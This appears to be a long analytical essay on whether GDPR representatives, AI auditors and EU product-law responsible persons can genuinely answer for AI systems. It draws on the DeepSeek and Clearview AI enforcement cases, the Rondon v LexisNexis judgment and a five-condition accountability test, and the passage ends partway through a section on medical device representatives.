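# Can third-party representatives, auditors and compliance vendors answer for AI systems?

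## What does it mean for an intermediary to answer for an AI system?

A compliance intermediary is an outside body that represents a regulated firm or audits, certifies or documents its compliance with the law. Regulators of artificial intelligence depend on such bodies partly because many providers, the firms that develop AI systems and place them on the market, have no office in the countries where people use their products. Regulators are also short of staff. European data protection authorities "don't have the time and resources to actively investigate every new thing", Vincenzo Tiani of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said in IAPP's *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*. Intermediaries closer to the provider therefore supply the local address, the paperwork or the inspection, but they may not be able to answer for the system.

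The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and offered its chatbot across the European Union without an establishment there. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company in that position to appoint a representative in the Union, and DeepSeek had none. The Greek data protection authority opened an investigation on 6 February and ordered the company to appoint one on 21 May, according to the entry *Greece* in the Digital Policy Alert database. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that DeepSeek told the authority on 28 May that it had appointed Prighter EU Rep GmbH, a firm in Vienna, and that the authority closed the file the next day.

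Suppose a regulator writes to Prighter in Vienna and asks how DeepSeek protects European users' prompts on servers in China. Prighter describes a representative as an "addressee" for authorities and individuals. It covers standard requests from authorities, such as a request for the client's records of processing activities (the register of what personal data a company uses, and why), but a question about servers in China is not a standard request. Even when an individual asks for the deletion of personal data, Prighter handles the formalities and the client decides what happens in its own database. The representative can log the regulator's letter, explain the law to its client and chase a reply, but it has to forward the letter to the client to get an answer.

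Regulators did want answers of this kind. On 6 May 2025, three weeks before the appointment, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop sending user data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or withdraw its apps from the German stores. On 27 June, a month after the appointment, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) announced that DeepSeek had not complied and had offered no "convincing evidence" of equivalent protection in China. The commissioner had written to DeepSeek, not Prighter, so the episode doesn't show whether Prighter was diligent. But only DeepSeek could have produced the evidence, even after the appointment on 28 May.

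### The kinds of intermediary

Representatives are one kind among several. The table sets out the usual arrangements, from which particular laws depart.

| Kind | Who appoints it | Who pays | Whom it serves | What it normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative: a person or firm in the regulator's territory that deals with authorities for a foreign company | The company, by written mandate | The company | The company, as a channel for authorities and individuals | The mandate, letters, and the records the company hands over |
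| Responsible person: the operator in the EU that product law names as answerable for set compliance tasks | The manufacturer by mandate, or the law itself, which can place the duty on an importer or a warehouse operator | The manufacturer, or the operator out of its own trade | Market surveillance authorities, alongside its own business | The declaration of conformity and, on request, the technical file |
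| Auditor: an outside assessor of a firm or a system | Usually the firm under audit | Usually the same firm | In principle, those who rely on the report | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it |
| Notified body: a certifier that an EU state authorises to assess products before sale | The state authorises it; the provider picks it | The provider, through fees | The public, as a gatekeeper to the market | Technical documentation, quality procedures, sometimes the product itself |
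| Compliance vendor: a seller of advice, templates or software for compliance | The firm that buys | The same firm | Its customer | What the customer uploads or types in |

In nearly every row, the firm whose compliance is at issue pays the intermediary. The roles also overlap in practice. Prighter acts as a representative, but it also sells privacy software and gives its clients pre-filled templates for the processing records that it will later show to an authority on request. This isn't improper, and a small company may well end up with better records. But a regulator who receives a tidy register from a representative may be reading the representative's own template, completed by the client.

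### Accountability with a third party in the middle

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, a company that publishes a safety report has not yet accounted for anything, because publication alone gives no one the power to question the company or to act on a bad answer.

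The introductory chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into the same steps and quotes the scholar Olsen, who says someone has to establish the facts, apply standards to the conduct, and be able to impose sanctions. Doing all this is hard even when only two parties are involved.

In Bovens's account, an actor explains its own conduct, whereas a representative or auditor has to explain somebody else's. An auditor, for example, cannot justify the choice of training data because it did not make that choice. For an intermediary, substantive accountability therefore means that it can explain the system accurately, answer questions about it, get faults corrected and face consequences for its own failures, such as careless work. Nominal accountability means that it holds the title but lacks the knowledge, power or exposure to consequences needed to give a real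 answer. Neither kind relieves the provider of its own duties.

In *Theorizing regulatory intermediaries*, the political scientists Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal put an intermediary at the centre of the usual picture of regulation, in which a regulator makes rules and a target must follow them. They call the result the regulator–intermediary–target (RIT) model. Intermediaries in this model contribute expertise, help targets put rules into practice, monitor behaviour and build trust. *Introducing regulatory intermediaries*, by the same three scholars, adds that an intermediary may assist the regulator, the target or both, and that it brings its own capabilities, authority and legitimacy.

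An intermediary may work for either the regulator or the target. An auditor gives the regulator information about the target, while a representative mostly passes the regulator's demands to the target and returns what the target chooses to send. *Enriching the RIT framework* (Abbott and colleagues) therefore stresses how intermediaries are selected, and by whom. It also discusses chains of regulatory actors. In AI compliance, for example, a vendor might write a provider's policies, an auditor might read the policies and find them complete, and a regulator might accept the auditor's report. All three could do their jobs properly without anyone examining the AI system.

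### How form parts from substance

Firms and regulators may be acting in bad faith when they settle for an intermediary who cannot answer for an AI system, but sociologists have also described how this can happen without bad faith.

In the oldest account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt offices, procedures and titles partly because the society around them expects a proper organisation to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources and improves the chances of survival, whether or not the work improves. Following the new structure literally would often interfere with the work, so the organisation keeps the structure for outsiders to see and runs its daily activity separately. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling, and it weakens internal coordination and control.

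GDPR representation is open to decoupling almost by design, because the fine for failing to appoint a required representative gives a company a strong reason to have one but no reason to choose one who understands its models. Prighter puts that fine at up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Its own subscriptions start at €39 a month for the smallest clients, and a large AI company will pay more. It advertises a sign-up that takes a couple of minutes and a check of the company's details and power of attorney that usually takes a couple of hours.

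The accounting scholar Michael Power had doubts about auditing as a remedy, even though auditors inspect organisations directly. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the spread of audits to political demands for accountability and control. Organisations meet those demands by formalising their performance so that it can be audited: they write procedures, keep logs and set up internal control systems, which take on a public role. The auditor can then examine the controls instead of the activity they are meant to govern, and people expect more of the resulting report than the audit was able to deliver. Power's subtitle refers to such audits as "rituals of verification". An AI audit that confirms that a risk policy exists, but never runs the model, would fit the description.

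Audits can still be useful. For example, an engineer can use a log kept for an auditor to find a fault. Power (2019) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that accounting and auditing do not inherently destroy value and may add to it. The harm comes when people treat the documents as a substitute for what they document.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, traced the problem to the law itself. She began with American civil rights legislation, which banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it. According to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, employers had to work out what discrimination meant and measure their own compliance. Lawyers and personnel specialists helped them devise policies, offices and complaint procedures, which spread from firm to firm. In a chapter of *Working Law* on "legal deference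 to symbolic compliance", Edelman (2016) describes how judges come to treat the presence of such structures as evidence that an employer obeys the law, so that regulated firms and their advisers help set the standard that courts apply to those firms.

AI laws contain many terms that invite this treatment. Someone has to interpret a duty to keep risk "acceptable" or to take "appropriate" measures, and a vendor with a checklist will often do so before a court does. The foreword to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025* describes something similar happening with the GDPR. The commissioner writes that data protection advice suddenly became lucrative when the regulation arrived, that advisers stoked fears and complicated simple things, and that many organisations went on to produce documentation for its own sake, losing sight of the task of checking whether their data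 processing was lawful. The commissioner was writing as the European Commission proposed to simplify the GDPR, when a regulator has some interest in blaming advisers for the bureaucracy. Still, the description closely matches Edelman's mechanism, and it comes from an office that sees such documentation.

### The five conditions

The following five conditions are a working test of whether an intermediary can avoid these problems. Each draws on the work discussed above, though none of that work proposes them as a set.

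1. Access. The intermediary can see enough of the system, the records and the people behind it to establish facts. Without this, Bovens's duty to explain comes down to repeating what the provider says.
2. Competence. It understands what it sees well enough to take a follow-up question. Power's auditor who examines controls because the activity itself is too hard to judge falls short here.
3. Leverage over the firm. It can get something changed, for instance by withholding a certificate the provider needs or by ending a mandate the provider cannot do without. Decoupling survives where the people who maintain the formal structure have no hold on the work.
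4. Independence, for assessors only. Its judgement does not bend towards the firm that selects or pays it. The concern of Abbott and colleagues with selection leads here, and so does the evidence on audit capture, which a later section takes up.
5. Exposure to consequences. It stands to lose money, its licence or its position if it does its own job badly. This is the last element of Bovens's definition, applied to the intermediary's conduct and not to the provider's.

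All five come in degrees. An intermediary can be strong on one and very weak on another, and the strength does not make up for the weakness. An expert with no access to the system can only speculate about it. An insider who knows the system fully but has no leverage can report a fault for years without getting it fixed. Imposing heavy liability on a representative who cannot see the system mostly raises the price of representation.

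The fourth condition is restricted because a representative is not expected to be neutral. It acts on its client's instructions, under a mandate the client has signed. Prighter tells prospective clients that its team is their "first line of defence" against requests from individuals and authorities. The firm also will not serve one client both as representative and as data protection officer, the person who monitors a company's compliance from within. It explains that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sees a possible conflict of obligations and interests between the two roles once enforcement proceedings begin. Partiality is therefore part of a representative's job, not a failing. By contrast, the opinion of an auditor or a notified body is worth having only if the provider could not dictate it.

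### The case for modest roles

An intermediary who fails most of the test may still be worth having. In February 2025, when DeepSeek had no representative in the Union, Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, argued in *DeepSeek and data protection* (2025) that this made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights to see, correct or delete their data, and left cooperation with the authorities uncertain. An address in Europe, staff who recognise a deletion request, and a firm that has undertaken to pass it on would help someone in Luxembourg who wants a chat history deleted, even if none of the staff are experts on language models. Christakis and Raj likewise see a reachable entity within the territory as the minimum needed to make rights and supervisory powers usable in practice.

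DeepSeek's case in South Korea shows both the value and the limits of a local contact. The company had no registered representative there either, so the country's privacy regulator emailed its first questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February at the regulator's request and appointed a local representative during the proceedings. By the time downloads resumed on 28 April, it had also let users keep their prompts out of training, published a privacy policy in Korean, introduced an age check and blocked the data transfers the regulator objected to. As part of the settlement, the regulator required continuing supervision, with in-country agents and inspections at least twice a year.

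The representative probably made the later supervision easier, but DeepSeek had begun to cooperate before it appointed one, and only the company could carry out the repairs. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference between DeepSeek's conduct in Korea and in Europe to the regulator's enforcement leverage and market incentives as well as to "structural accountability mechanisms", and they point to the Korean authority's record of tough enforcement. Having a representative to contact helps a regulator that already has some power over the provider, but it doesn't give the regulator that power.

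People may mistake an intermediary's modest role for a larger one. A privacy policy names a representative so that users know where to write. If a regulator, customer or court takes that name as a sign that someone in Europe understands and vouches for the system, the appointment has done some harm as well as good.

### Two intermediaries put to the test

The first example is a representative at the cheapest end of the market, which does little more than run a postbox. It has access to its mandate, its correspondence and a register of processing activities that the client wrote. It may be competent in privacy law, but it has never examined the model. Its leverage is limited to giving advice and, as a last resort, resigning, which would put the client in breach until the client found a replacement at a similar price. Independence does not apply. It has little legal exposure because its client's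 breaches are not its own, a distinction the English High Court drew in the Rondon judgment. Its accountability for the AI system is therefore nominal. It can answer quite well for the narrow task of receiving letters, forwarding them promptly and producing the register, and a regulator could reasonably hold it to that.

A representative can do more than pass on messages. Prighter rejects the label "postbox" and says it has privacy professionals in every location. The law firm Bird & Bird, which sells a competing service, tells clients that a representative should understand and keep up to date with their processing activities. A representative who does this has more access and competence than one who only forwards messages. But both firms are advertising, and neither promise gives the representative more control over what the client does.

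At the other extreme, a provider lets an auditor run the model without restrictions, read the training records and internal test results, and interview staff. This auditor meets the access condition more fully than any representative could, but it may not meet the others. Its competence depends on whether its staff can design a test that the provider's own engineers did not think of. Its leverage depends on the consequences of a bad report. If the provider needs a clean report to sell its product, the auditor can insist on repairs, but if the audit is voluntary and confidential, the provider can ignore the findings. The auditor's independence is doubtful if the provider chose it, pays its fee and decides on its next contract. Its exposure is limited mostly to its reputation if its contract disclaims all liability and the regulator has no power to strike it off.

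Even an auditor who meets all five conditions answers only for the truth of its findings about the system as it was when examined. Providers retrain and update their models, sometimes within weeks, so an auditor whose access ended with the report cannot say whether those findings hold for the version people are using now.

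## What can a GDPR representative be made to answer for?

Before the GDPR, a 1995 EU directive required foreign companies to appoint a local representative if they used equipment in a member state to process personal data. Very few seem to have done so, according to IAPP's *Representatives under Art. 27 of the GDPR*. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and dropped the equipment condition, so the duty now applies even to companies that have nothing in Europe except users. The GDPR does not make it entirely clear what the representative owes those users and the authorities, and EU regulators have changed their position on this.

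### Who must appoint a representative, and for what

Article 27 covers companies without an establishment in the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. In its *Guidelines 3/2018 territorial scope* (2019), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) looks for signs that a company intends to serve people in the EU, such as advertising aimed at an EU country, prices in euros or delivery to a member state. A website being accessible from the EU is not enough. In one of the EDPB's examples, the owner of a Turkish website that prints family photo albums needs a representative because the site is available in English, French, Dutch and German and posts albums to countries including Germany, France and the Benelux countries. DeepSeek's app is clearly aimed at people in the EU too. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection noted that it had a German description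 in the app stores and worked in German.

The exceptions are narrow. Foreign public authorities do not need a representative. A company is exempt only if its processing is occasional, involves no large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The EDPB counts processing as occasional only if it happens outside the regular course of business, so a provider that runs a public chatbot every day does not qualify.

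The company appoints its representative by written mandate. The representative can be an individual, a law firm or a consultancy, but must be in a member state where some of the affected people are. One representative can act for many companies. No authority approves the choice, and the company doesn't have to notify one. But the company must name the representative in the privacy information it gives users, so a regulator may learn of the appointment that way.

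Authorities and individuals can then write to the representative as well as the company, or instead of it, on any issue related to the processing. This is the representative's main job under Article 27, which ISW Legal's *Representatives of controllers not established in the Union* reproduces. The EDPB adds that the representative should in principle deal with people in their own language, with a team's help if necessary.

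The representative has two further duties of its own. Under Article 30 it must keep the register of processing activities and produce it when an authority asks. In its 2018 draft the EDPB called the register a "joint obligation" of company and representative. Under the final text, the company is responsible for the content and updates, and the representative for being able to provide the register. A representative who promptly produces the register therefore seems to meet the GDPR's requirements, even if the client's information in it is wrong.

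Article 58(1)(a) goes further by letting an authority order a company or its representative to provide any information the authority needs for its work. It comes closer than any other provision to making a representative explain an AI system. An authority could formally order Prighter, in Vienna, to answer the question about DeepSeek's Chinese servers, but Prighter would still have to get the answer from DeepSeek. The EDPB expects a client to give its representative the information needed for the register, which is much less than the representative would need to explain how a model works.

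### Recital 80 and the question of liability

Recital 80 suggests that the representative has more to answer for than the liaison and filing duties described so far. According to its last sentence, in the text on ISW Legal, the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" when the company fails to comply. A recital is part of the preamble to an EU law and explains the purpose of the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but the articles create the obligations.

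On one reading, the sentence makes the representative stand in for its client, so that an authority could fine it, or an individual could sue it, for what the client did. This reading fits both the wording and the purpose of the sentence, because someone in Lyon can reach a firm in Vienna much more easily than one in Hangzhou. On the other reading, the proceedings are still against the client and only go through the representative. Recital 80 supports this second reading, because two sentences earlier it provides that the appointment does not affect the client's own responsibility. Article 27(5) also preserves legal action against the client, and no article requires the representative to pay in the client's place.

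The EDPB first took the view that representatives could themselves face enforcement. Its 2018 draft stated that the intention was to let authorities act against them "in the same way as against controllers or processors" (the companies that decide how to use personal data, and those that handle it for them), including by imposing fines. CEDPO (2019), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, questioned the passage on liability in its response. It also described a limited role for the representative, who simply relays information that the company provides.

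The final guidelines of November 2019 reversed the position. Mishcon de Reya's *No direct liability for EU representatives under GDPR says EDPB* calls this a "notable about-turn". The EDPB now writes that the GDPR creates no "substitutive liability" of the representative. Authorities may start proceedings through the representative and send it the orders and fines they impose on the company, but the company abroad still owes the fines. Authorities can hold the representative directly liable only for its own duties under Articles 30 and 58(1)(a).

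The EDPB's final reading fits the articles better, but it gives Recital 80 little effect, since an authority hardly needs a representative to deliver a letter. The Clearview AI cases below suggest that delivery is more useful than it sounds.

### Suing the representative: Rondon v LexisNexis

The English High Court faced the same question in 2021, in a claim by Baldo Sansó Rondón, a businessman. World Compliance Inc (WorldCo), an American company, publishes a database of profiles that helps businesses comply with laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers* explains. Lewis Silkin's *Standing in the shoes of controllers* (2021) adds that potential employers may be among WorldCo's customers, so an entry can matter a lot to the person in it. Sansó Rondón objected to his profile and alleged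 various GDPR breaches. He sued WorldCo's representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd, but not WorldCo itself.

LexisNexis was a data analytics and risk intelligence business, and probably understood a screening database far better than most representatives understand their clients' products. That expertise didn't affect the outcome, because both sides accepted that WorldCo fell under the GDPR and that the case depended entirely on what the regulation provides about representatives.

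Rondón relied on Recital 80, under which a representative should be subject to enforcement proceedings when its client breaks the rules. He argued that a person wronged by the client can therefore bring those proceedings against the representative. LexisNexis replied that he had sued the wrong defendant, because a representative could not be liable for what a controller had done. It applied to have the claim struck out, which means ended without a trial.

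Mrs Justice Collins Rice agreed with LexisNexis on 28 May 2021. According to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, she held that the last sentence of Recital 80 must be read in context, and that legislators who wanted representatives to be liable would have said so more clearly in the operative provisions. Law Gazette's *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd* (2021) reports the ruling that the claim had no basis in law.

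The judge nevertheless called the role "bespoke, limited but important", as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Interpretation of Art 27 Representative Liability under the EU GDPR*. The representative has to deal with individuals and regulators, keep the register and respond when an authority uses its powers to demand information. It can fail at these tasks, but it doesn't have to defend its client's conduct as if that conduct were its own.

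The reasoning is persuasive as a reading of the text, but it meant that Rondón could only sue WorldCo and would have had to enforce any judgment against an American company. The rejected reading would have let him hold LexisNexis liable instead, even though it had not published the profile.

Lawyers cite the case widely, but its authority is limited. It comes from a single judge in a country that has left the EU and now has its own version of Article 27, so it binds no court in a member state. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Recital 80 means in the EU. Neither the judgment nor the EDPB's guidance settles what a member state may add in its own legislation. An appeal was reportedly due in early 2022, so the ruling needs checking before anyone relies on it, even in England. JD Supra's *Further Clarity on Liability* warned at the time that the outcome could make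 representation less practical and more expensive.

### Fines for having no representative

A company can be fined for not having a representative in the EU, even if representatives are rarely liable for anything themselves. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021) describes one such case. Locatefamily.com publishes people's addresses and telephone numbers, often without their knowledge. Because the site had no EU representative, people had trouble getting their details removed. The authority fined the company solely for not having a representative.

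The Dutch DPA also tried to force an appointment. WSGR Data Advisor's *Locatefamily.com Fined EUR 525,000 for Failure to Appoint an EU Representative* (2021) reports that the company had until 18 March 2021 to name a representative, and would then owe €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000. The penalty under the order would therefore stop growing after twelve weeks. On 13 May, the day after the announcement, ISME's *Dutch DPA imposes fine of €525,000 on Locatefamily.com* (2021) found no evidence of an appointment.

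Collecting the fine would be harder still, because commentators disagree about where the company is based. ISME describes it as American, Prighter's *Commentary on the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposing a fine* presumes it is Canadian, and Doyle Clayton's *Failure to appoint an EU representative results in €525,000 fine* calls its base unclear. The announcement of the fine does not show that it was paid. WSGR Data Advisor contrasts the case with one from 2014, under pre-GDPR law, in which the Dutch authority took similar action against WhatsApp. WhatsApp set up an establishment in Ireland before the fine became final. It presumably had a European business to protect, which may not be true of this company, a directory that does not publish its own address.

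Clearview AI is a better test because its location is known. The New York company built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs of faces, which several European authorities found unlawful. The Greek regulator fined it €20 million and listed Article 27 among the breaches, according to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. It also found that Clearview had broken the rules by not appointing a representative and by not answering two requests for access to personal data, according to the EDPB's summary, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Austria's authority did not fine the company but ordered it to delete a complainant's data and appoint a representative, as IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* reports.

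Clearview did not treat these decisions as binding. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch fine "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* reports that France added a further penalty because Clearview had not complied with its order. Italy fined the company €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the fine was still unpaid and the data was still on Clearview's servers.

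Three years after the Italian authority's decision against Clearview, one of its members, Guido Scorza, said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify the company officially, Biometric Update reports. A representative in Milan or Vienna could have received the papers in a day, and would also have had to accept the two access requests that Clearview ignored in the Netherlands. But Clearview's lawyers had clearly heard about the fines, and a representative would not have changed the company's reason for not paying, which was that it didn't think Europe could make it pay.

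The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they were not allowed to use Clearview's services. Those organisations can't ignore a Dutch regulator as easily as Clearview can from New York.

### DeepSeek before and after its appointment

DeepSeek appointed a representative after first resisting European regulators. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, questioned the company on 28 January 2025. Within two days DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority judged this answer wholly insufficient in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, listed the lack of a representative among the breaches and barred DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy.

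The Garante's ban only partly cut off access to DeepSeek in Italy. DeepSeek removed its app from the Italian stores, but when the authority checked, people who had already registered and visitors to the website could still use the service. Christakis and Raj found that the ban was still in force a year later, with no sign of a settlement like the one that let OpenAI restore ChatGPT in Italy within weeks in 2023.

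Other authorities then took up the question of representation itself. heise online's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek* reports that eight German state commissioners opened coordinated proceedings on 14 February 2025. In May the Greek authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative, and it appointed Prighter a week later. Christakis and Raj infer from this speed that regulators may get faster results by enforcing a clear-cut duty with a specific remedy than by opening a broad inquiry into data practices. They are probably right about the speed, but naming a representative was also among the least demanding things any regulator had asked of DeepSeek, and Berlin's request about the data flows themselves was unsuccessful.

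On 27 June, when Prighter had been in place for a month, the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to The Edge Singapore (2025), she decided against fining DeepSeek because she would not have been able to enforce the penalty in China. This is the most direct evidence on whether the representative mattered. Under the EDPB's guidelines, Kamp could have addressed a fine to Prighter in Vienna, but she evidently did not think this would make it easier to collect.

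The app stores did not help much either. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that by August Google had said it did not intend to remove the app and Apple had not responded. Both were still offering it in Germany in January 2026. Google may have had a good reason. Christakis and Raj doubt Berlin's legal theory because the EDPB does not treat data that a foreign company collects directly from users as a "transfer" under the chapter Berlin relied on. The stores' inaction therefore counts only slightly against Prighter, and less than the decision not to fine.

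Some things improved for European users, but the timing doesn't suggest that the representative was the cause. DeepSeek published a privacy policy with a section for Europe, including its legal grounds for using personal data, in February 2025, three months before it appointed Prighter. When Christakis and Raj reviewed DeepSeek's European terms eight months after the appointment, they found no clear equivalent of the opt-out from training that it had introduced in South Korea. The current policy names Prighter as the contact for requests about personal data. A better measure of Prighter's work would be how many requests it has forwarded and how many DeepSeek has granted, but only the two companies can know that.

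Christakis and Raj also note that since April 2025 South Korea has required foreign companies with a Korean business unit to designate that unit as their representative, whereas the GDPR lets companies hire a third party. A company's own office can call colleagues at headquarters and often has assets that a regulator can reach. But a similar rule in Europe would have done little about DeepSeek, because the company had no office there.

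### What representatives sell

Most public information about the market comes from firms selling the service. In its sales material, Prighter invites companies to appoint it and "remove doubt surrounding your GDPR compliance". The appointment can settle whether a company complies with Article 27, but not whether it complies with the rest of the regulation. The service also includes wording for the client's privacy policy and access to offices or partners in the major member states, which is useful to a small company that would otherwise have to find its own lawyer in each.

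Prighter's cheapest subscription costs €468 a year. If a representative had to pay a fine the size of Locatefamily.com's, it would need a year's fees from about 1,120 clients at that price. No firm could charge so little and also answer for what its clients do with data. While the EDPB's draft still exposed representatives to fines, some tried to negotiate "hefty indemnities", according to Mishcon de Reya. An indemnity is the client's promise to reimburse the representative, and it is weakest where the representative needs it most, because a client that ignores regulators may also fail to reimburse its representative.

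The EDPB's change of position made representatives affordable by removing most of what they might have had to answer for. That was a reasonable trade-off if the aim was to give every foreign company a European address. But the change leaves representatives little financial reason to turn away a client whose practices look unlawful, or even to ask about those practices.

It is unclear how many companies comply with Article 27. Prighter describes a widespread "compliance gap" that anyone who reads privacy policies can see. In *GDPR EU representative enforcement continues*, Tim Bell, the managing director of DataRep, reports that regulators increasingly fine companies without a representative. Both firms sell representative services, and neither statement gives a count. Authorities can't easily count the companies that comply, because companies don't have to notify them when they appoint a representative.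 A researcher could get a fair estimate by sampling the privacy policies of foreign companies with European users, because those policies have to name the company's representative.

### The representative under the five conditions

A cheap postbox representative fails most of the five conditions, and Article 27 doesn't require a more expensive one to meet them either. An Article 58(1)(a) order obliges the representative to give the authority information, but doesn't give the representative any right to inspect the client's systems. The EDPB defines the competence it asks for as being able to communicate with individuals and authorities in the right languages, which a representative can do without knowing anything about language models. LexisNexis shows that a representative can be better informed, but a client has no legal reason to look for one that is.

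The GDPR doesn't give the representative more leverage over its client either. DeepSeek found a representative within a week of the Greek order, so a threat by Prighter to resign would hardly worry the company. On the EDPB's reading, the representative is liable only for its own duties to keep records of processing and give regulators information. Only assessors are required to be independent.

A GDPR representative is therefore accountable for an AI system in name only, however diligent it is. It can have real accountability for communication, and regulators could enforce this more. An authority that doubts a representative could order it to disclose when it forwarded a letter, whom it deals with at the company and how long the company took to reply. Prighter could answer all of these questions about DeepSeek from its own files, and the answers would show whether anyone at DeepSeek was reading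 the letters.

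## Does EU product law ask more of its responsible persons?

A GDPR representative can do its whole job without knowing whether its client obeys the law. EU product law is meant to achieve more. When a market surveillance authority, the national body that inspects goods on sale, finds a dangerous toy, it needs someone who can show how the maker tested the toy and get it off the market. If the factory is in Shenzhen, a business in the EU has to do this, and under some laws the same business must compensate a buyer injured by the product.

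A talking toy might have a speaker and a Wi-Fi chip, and send a child's questions to a language model on the manufacturer's servers outside Europe. Toys and radio equipment both fall under Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), known as the Market Surveillance Regulation, so the manufacturer may sell the toy in the EU only if a business there takes on a set of tasks. That business can be an importer or an authorised representative with a written mandate. If there is neither, the tasks fall to a fulfilment service provider, a business that stores, packs or ships goods it doesn't own.

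Four other laws have a similar role. Article 16 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), covers consumer goods that have no specific EU rules. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Article 4 of Regulation 2019/1020* (2025), the Commission left cosmetics and medical devices out when it proposed Article 4 because they already had separate regimes. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals only with compensation.

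| Law | Who answers in the EU for a foreign maker | Must hold | Must check | Must do | Pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Surveillance Regulation, Article 4 | Importer, authorised representative or, failing both, fulfilment provider | The declaration of conformity, with access to the technical file | That both documents exist | Answer authorities, report risks, see that faults are corrected | National penalties for its own failures |
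| GPSR, Article 16 | The same | Access to the technical file | Where the risk calls for it, that the product matches its file and labelling | The same, and show evidence of its checks | National penalties for its own failures |
| Cosmetics Regulation, Articles 4 and 5 | Importer, or a person it appoints who accepts in writing | The product information file, for ten years after the last batch | That a qualified assessor has assessed the product's safety | Ensure the product is safe and lawful, and withdraw or recall it if not | National penalties, including for an unsafe product |
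| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 11 | Authorised representative | Copies of the technical file, declaration and certificates | That the documents exist and the manufacturer completed the right assessment | Pass on complaints and requests for samples, drop a manufacturer that breaks the rules | Harm from defective devices, if the manufacturer has breached its duties |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 8 | Importer and authorised representative or, failing both, fulfilment provider | Nothing | Nothing | Disclose evidence if a court orders it | Injury, property damage and loss of data caused by a defect |

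### From a declaration on file to a safe product

Much of the work under Article 4 is clerical. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which states that the product meets EU rules, and compiles a technical file of designs, risk analyses and test results. The operator in the EU checks that both documents exist, keeps the declaration and makes sure that authorities can get the file. It doesn't have to decide whether the declaration is true, so a representative for the talking toy could do this part of the job with only the two documents.

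The remaining duties go beyond Article 27 of the GDPR. When an authority gives reasons for a request, the operator must supply all the information needed to demonstrate that the toy conforms, in a language the authority easily understands. If the operator has reason to believe that the toy presents a risk, it must tell the authorities without being asked, whereas a GDPR representative has no duty to report its own client. It must also make sure that someone corrects any fault or at least reduces the risk. But a representative who never examines the toy will seldom have reason to believe that it presents a risk, so the duty to report most affects those who examine toys closely. The Market Surveillance Regulation requires representatives to have the "appropriate means" for their tasks but does not specify any staff or budget.

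Under the GPSR, the responsible person may have to check the product itself. The technical file can be short. According to the European Parliament's summary, the manufacturer carries out an internal risk analysis and describes at least the product and the characteristics that matter for its safety. The responsible person must then check regularly, where the risks justify it, that the product matches this file. For a high chair, that means somebody has to inspect a chair, though the chair can match the file and still have a hazard the manufacturer overlooked. The European Commission describes these extra checks as applying to goods without harmonised EU rules, so the representative for a plain high chair may have to check more than the one for a toy with a language model in it.

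Cosmetics law gives its responsible person the heaviest duties. The responsible person answers for the safety of a face cream as well as for its safety paperwork. A qualified assessor, such as a toxicologist or a pharmacist, must assess the cream before it goes on sale. If the cream breaks the rules, the responsible person must correct, withdraw or recall it, even if a factory abroad wrote the safety file. It must also report serious side effects to the authorities. An importer can limit this risk because it can stop buying the cream, but a firm that only sells the use of its name and address would be taking on a risk it doesn't control.

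### Qualified staff and joint liability for medical devices

The Medical Devices Regulation already applies to some AI, because software intended for diagnosis or treatment counts as a device. A company outside the EU that sells a program for finding tumours on scans therefore needs an authorised representative.

This representative must have at least one person with expertise in EU device regulation permanently at its disposal. Under Article 15, that person needs either a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science and a year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for devices, or four years of such experience without the degree. The law therefore sets a minimum level of competence, which the GDPR does not, but the required expertise is in regulation. A lawyer with a year's experience in the field qualifies but may not understand why the program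 mistakes a scar for a tumour.

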